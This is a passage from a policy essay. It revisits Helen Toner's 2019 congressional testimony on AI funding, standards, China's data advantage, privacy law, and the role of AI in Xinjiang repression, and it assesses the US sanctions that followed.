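Congress did more for her request than the Commission had. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, began setting up AI research institutes in 2020, each with about $20 million over five years. A law that took effect in January 2021 authorized almost $5 billion for the NSF's AI work over five years. But an authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $15.6 billion for the whole NSF in 2024, but Congress provided about $9 billion.

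For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF to $3.9 billion, less than half its budget. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion. That is more than the $8.1 billion the agency had in 2019, when Toner testified, but prices have since risen by about a quarter, so it has less to spend in real terms. AI's share of the budget has grown, so AI research has received more money, as Toner asked, even though the total has shrunk after inflation. In 2025 the NSF also cancelled more than a thousand grants it had already awarded, so laboratories can't count on funding lasting through a five-year doctorate.

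### What she meant by standards

Lewis asked Toner what kind of standards she meant, and she said people used the word for many different things. Some meant ethical principles, such as the five that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had just published, or those published by a group in Beijing. Toner thought such statements were positive but so far too general to be very useful.

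She was more interested in safety and reliability. She said machine-learning systems were not very reliable and were easy to attack, and that engineers had no good way to measure when one was ready for a safety-critical use. The systems of 2019 were not ready for such uses. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. This works for an autopilot routine that must keep a number within limits, but not for a neural network that has to recognize pedestrians, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

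The alternative is testing, which can require an enormous number of miles. If a car has a rate of $r$ fatal accidents per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than $r$, the car must drive about $3/r$ miles with no deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that this would take 275 million miles for the rate of human drivers in the United States, which was about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The developer would have to start again after any major change to the software. A good standard could specify which simulated tests, smaller accidents or other evidence may substitute for those miles.

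In January 2018, more than 30 Chinese companies and academic bodies produced a white paper on AI standards under a government institute. Ding found the word "standards" 24 times in the State Council's AI plan, almost as often as "policy". He thought China wanted standards to make systems reliable, but also to help its companies abroad and give it a say in the rules. In April 2018, the international standards committee for AI held its first meeting in Beijing. The committee's chairman worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and an American body ran its secretariat, so neither country could dictate the standards.

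To address competition with China, the Commission recommended a study of Chinese influence on international standards bodies. Toner had asked for money so that NIST could do the technical work on standards. Knowing how China lobbies these bodies is of limited use if the United States has no good proposals to bring to them.

NIST has since done much of this work, though on small budgets. The January 2021 law authorized about $390 million for its AI activities over five years. In January 2023 NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which many companies have used to organize their own checks. That November the Biden administration created an AI safety institute within NIST, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and focused it more on security and competition with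 China. CAISI has since compared DeepSeek with American models, so the NIST funding Toner requested has helped give Washington a far better view of Chinese AI than any witness had in 2019.

Toner's question is still mostly unanswered. NIST's framework and the international committee's main standard, published in December 2023, set out how an organization should manage AI. A company can follow every step and still not know how often its model will fail in a hospital. CAISI mostly measures what models can do rather than how dependably they do it.

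### Values and information

Toner's first general suggestion was to put liberal democratic values "front and center". She argued that they were the foundation of America's alliances and attracted enterprising people. She also told Roy Kamphausen that employees of American technology companies believed in these values and would be more willing to work with a government that shared them. She offered no evidence on how much values matter to researchers compared with pay, colleagues and equipment. Indian graduates, who come from a democracy, stayed in America almost as often as Chinese graduates, which suggests that careers explain much of the choice. Values could still affect close decisions, particularly for someone who expects trouble at home or feels unwelcome in America.

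Her advice to inform researchers wherever possible, instead of restricting them, had more support from others and may have had more influence. The Commission recommended a university advisory board under the FBI, where officials and universities could discuss threats to research. The idea owed more to Kania than to Toner. Kania's written testimony cited an April 2018 letter in which the American Council on Education, an association of universities, urged the FBI to bring back a similar board. Universities wanted the government to share what it knew. Some Chinese-born scientists had reason to be warier of a board run by the FBI, because the FBI also investigated them. Kania's notes included the case of a professor whom prosecutors accused of sharing technology with China. They dropped the charges in 2015.

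In December 2019 Congress chose a less threatening host, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and ordered them to hold regular meetings between researchers and security agencies. In 2024 the NSF put $67 million over five years into a centre, led by the University of Washington, that helps universities judge the risks of foreign partnerships. This is close to what Toner had proposed, but it came on top of the visa ban, and she had wanted information to replace restrictions where possible.

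## Does China's data give it an advantage, and was AI central to repression in Xinjiang?

Toner wanted Congress to compete for researchers, but she saw less reason to worry about China's data. In 2019 many people in Washington thought China had an edge in AI because it had more internet users than any other country and looser privacy rules, so its companies could collect more training data. They often called data "the new oil". Xi Jinping had made a similar comparison in a 2013 speech to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to CNAS's *Opportunities and Challenges for Trade Policy in the Digital Economy*.

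### Is data the new oil?

Toner argued that data isn't interchangeable the way barrels of oil are. A machine learning system needs examples that are relevant to its task. Records of online shopping can teach a system to recommend products, but they don't help train a weapon. She thought the United States held more of the data that matters to armed forces. One reason, according to Ding, was that American forces had already used drones in the field and could learn from the records.

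Kania also thought people could exaggerate China's data advantage, and said the value of data depended on the application. She was more worried than Toner about medicine. The Chinese genetics company BGI was collecting huge amounts of biological data, and some Chinese healthcare companies had partnerships with American hospitals. Ding replied that American researchers often got access to Chinese patient data through such partnerships. Commissioner Michael Wessel asked whether the researchers could use it free of government control, and Ding conceded that they could not. Ding added that Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, got millions of miles of its driving data from simulation, which depends on computing power rather than population.

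Toner's argument fit the systems of 2019 well, but language models have weakened part of it. Laboratories train these models on vast, mixed collections of text, and armies can then use them for tasks such as summarizing intelligence reports. Text with no obvious military relevance therefore helps build tools that armies can use.

China's data has not given it much of an advantage in training language models, because laboratories in both countries can copy most of the text they need from the public web. About 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large free archive of the web, are in English and about 5 percent are in Chinese. Extra text also brings diminishing returns. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a language model's error caused by limited data shrinks in proportion to $D^{-0.28}$, where $D$ is the amount of training text. China has about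 four times as many people as the United States. If that somehow gave it four times as much text, this part of the error would be $4^{-0.28}$, or 68 percent, as large. The rest of the error, which comes from the model's size and the unpredictability of language, would not change.

Video may be an exception. ByteDance and Kuaishou run China's biggest short-video apps, and in 2025 their video generators were among the best in the world. Their video libraries probably helped. But Google has a comparable library in YouTube, so this looks more like an advantage for companies with video platforms than for China.

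### Stolen data and the Pentagon's own data

A government can also use data without training a model on it. Wessel worried about theft and mentioned the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer, which exposed the records of nearly 79 million people. Kania added the theft of US government personnel files, which Chinese intelligence could use to identify or pressure Americans.

Toner urged more spending on defensive cybersecurity, and she also thought the United States might be able to get inside any AI systems its adversaries used and turn them into a weakness. This was plausible, since researchers had already shown that small changes to an image could fool a recognition system and that false examples in the training data could corrupt one, but the same methods also work against American systems.

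Cybersecurity also doesn't stop companies from legally selling data. The Justice Department addressed this in April 2025 with a rule that bans or restricts the transfer of large sets of sensitive American data to China. For human genomes, the rule applies to sets covering more than 100 people. The rule is close to Kania's view because it treats particular kinds of data as dangerous.

Toner's view of data helps explain why she considered software buying and data storage the Pentagon's main AI problem. Years of drone footage are of little use for training if nobody has labelled the objects, or if each service keeps its files in a system the others can't open. In 2020 three of her CSET colleagues, Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn, published a study of data in military AI called *Messier than Oil*. The study supported her objection to the oil comparison, but it dealt mostly with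 how to measure a military data advantage and did not settle which country had one.

The war in Ukraine offers some support for Toner's claim that the United States was ahead. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about 2 million hours of battlefield drone video, and Chinese consumer data could not replace that footage. China has not fought a major war since 1979. It could still gather a lot of data from exercises, satellites and spying, and much of what the U.S. and Chinese militaries hold is secret, so Toner's claim is likely but unproven.

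### Privacy rules for companies and for the state

Toner also disputed the idea that Chinese people didn't care about privacy. She wrote that consumers were increasingly concerned and that the government was responding. A national standard on personal information took effect in May 2018. Its drafters borrowed heavily from the European Union's data protection law but made the standard somewhat friendlier to business. She described these rules as limiting companies, not the state. She wondered whether China might shape privacy practices abroad by regulating before the United States did.

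China did act first, with a Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in November 2021. General privacy bills failed in the U.S. Congress in 2022 and 2024. The Chinese law generally requires companies to have consent or another legal basis for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 5 percent of their annual revenue. In July 2022, regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion under this and two related laws.

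The law formally covers government bodies too, but they don't have to notify people if doing so would hinder their work. Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* explains that later rules on facial recognition similarly let police and other security forces identify people without permission. In Senate testimony, FDD (2022), a Washington think tank, described China's growing body of data law as a way to extend the Party's control, first over Chinese companies and then over foreigners. Toner was right that privacy rules would bind companies, but a company that has to protect data from its competitors may still have to give it to the state.

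China's advantage is also easiest to see in police data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. They estimated how much data each contract offered from the police agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. Data-rich contracts led companies to develop significantly more commercial software than data-poor ones did. This fits Toner's point that data must suit the task, since images of faces in the street can also train a system for shops. But it also means state surveillance gave Chinese companies an advantage that American companies could not easily match.

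### The dispute over Xinjiang

The most extreme surveillance was in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to one million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. In her written statement, Toner argued that the surveillance tools were widely available and that the decisive factor was the Party's willingness to use them. She therefore wanted measures condemning the repression rather than attempts to keep the technology from China.

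When Commissioner Kenneth Lewis asked about the repression in Xinjiang, Toner said that AI's role had been "a little overstated". She thought the Party would like outsiders to believe it had extremely sophisticated technology, when many of its methods were not sophisticated at all. Kania immediately disagreed, but Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland was short of time and moved on. A few minutes later, Kania argued that surveillance technologies were "really at the heart" of the repression and that even unfinished systems caused real fear.

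In between, Jeffrey Fiedler asked Toner whether she would bar American investment in companies that helped surveil and oppress people in Xinjiang. She said it was a measure to consider, but she didn't feel informed enough to give a clear yes or no. Fiedler replied that to him it was "clear as day". Toner then restated her answer, saying that a ban should probably be at the top of the list of responses and was very plausibly a good one.

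Her second answer is consistent with her written statement, since an investment ban withholds money and approval rather than technology. It also fits her opening remark that AI researchers would support measures clearly targeted at human rights abuses. Her hesitation is therefore surprising, because few measures would be better targeted. She may have been thinking of the practical effects. Hikvision, the largest of these companies, sold ordinary security cameras worldwide, and American pension funds held its shares, often through index funds.

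### How much did the technology matter?

Human Rights Watch published its study five weeks before the hearing. Its researchers obtained a copy of the phone app that officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the region's central policing system. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app to find out what data it collected and what tasks it assigned to officials. They had no password and never connected to the central system, so they could study the app's instructions but not the central system's data or any analysis it carried out.

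The app prompted officials to record details such as a person's exact height and the colour of their car. It treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The central system flagged people who used more electricity than normal, used a phone registered to someone else or left their home area without permission, and officials then had to investigate.

These findings support Toner's claim about the system's sophistication. Much of it appeared to run on simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the system flagged the driver for officials to investigate. It also needed a lot of human work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the work the system required. The study originally reported that the app used facial recognition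 from the Chinese company Megvii, but Human Rights Watch later said there was no evidence for this. *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019) noted the correction the day before the hearing.

However, a crude system can still be central to repression. According to leaked Chinese documents that journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged about 24,400 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees as further evidence that the platform picked out people for possible detention. Both leaks support Kania's view, though Toner could not have known about either in June 2019.

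Toner and Kania disagreed partly because Toner was talking about AI and Kania about surveillance technology, which includes checkpoints, cameras and databases. Toner's definition of AI makes that distinction harder to draw, because it included systems with hand-written rules, and the Xinjiang platform is largely such a system. Her claim is much stronger if AI means only machine learning.

Toner was probably right that the Party would have carried out mass repression without this technology. Under Mao, it tied people to their registered homes without computers. But the Xinjiang system let officials vary restrictions from person to person while most workers could still travel to their jobs, so the economy suffered less. If technology makes repression less economically damaging, the Party's willingness to repress may partly depend on the technology.

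There is some statistical evidence that AI does help the police. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 episodes of unrest across China from 2014 to 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Police bought more after unrest. To see whether the systems worked, the economists looked at weather, which affects whether people protest but which no government controls. They estimated that the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was

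$$0.92 - 0.23A,$$

where $A$ is how far an area's stock of police AI is above average, in standard deviations. One standard deviation more AI therefore cut the effect by a quarter. The same increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought.

Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so areas with more police AI might have differed in other ways. The economists tested several alternative explanations, including police hiring and local politicians' hopes of promotion, and found that they did not explain the result. The study provides less evidence about Xinjiang than about the rest of China because its main analysis left out provincial contracts, and the Xinjiang regional government issued almost 40 percent of the region's police AI contracts. Beraja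 and colleagues said explicitly that they did not conclude that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that companies benefited commercially from repression. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, including some for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. This strengthens Fiedler's case, because an American who invested in such a company could profit from the repression even if the company's growth came from sales to shops and offices.

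### What sanctions did

The U.S. government soon went further than Toner had suggested. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime, because of their role in the repression. Some units of the state-owned group behind the Xinjiang policing platform had faced similar restrictions since August 2018, but on national security grounds. In July 2020 the Treasury froze the American assets of Chen Quanguo, the Party secretary in Xinjiang, as Human Rights Watch had recommended.

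Fiedler's investment ban came in stages. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from buying shares in a list of companies with alleged military ties, including Hikvision. President Biden's order of June 2021 made surveillance technology a separate reason for a ban, giving the kind of clear explanation Toner had asked for. Since January 2025 another rule has prohibited Americans from financing Chinese companies that develop AI for mass surveillance by governments.

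The investment bans hurt the companies' reputations more than their funding. The U.S. Treasury blacklisted SenseTime on 10 December 2021, as the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers, found more support from Chinese state-backed funds and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Hikvision's revenue grew from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, although its annual profit fell from 12.4 billion to 12.0 billion. The sanctions may have reduced its profit, but so may China's property slump and weaker spending by local governments.

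Resellers made export restrictions harder to enforce. Thermo Fisher, an American company, said in February 2019 that it would stop selling DNA sequencers in Xinjiang, but in 2021 the New York Times found that police there were still buying its equipment through Chinese firms. This supports Toner's doubts about blocking widely available tools.

There is little evidence that any of these measures reduced surveillance in Xinjiang, where the police had built most of their system before October 2019. In December 2024, Hikvision said it was ending contracts held by five subsidiaries in Xinjiang that the U.S. government had blacklisted in 2023. So sanctions can probably make a company give up some of this work, but the police may already have the cameras by then.
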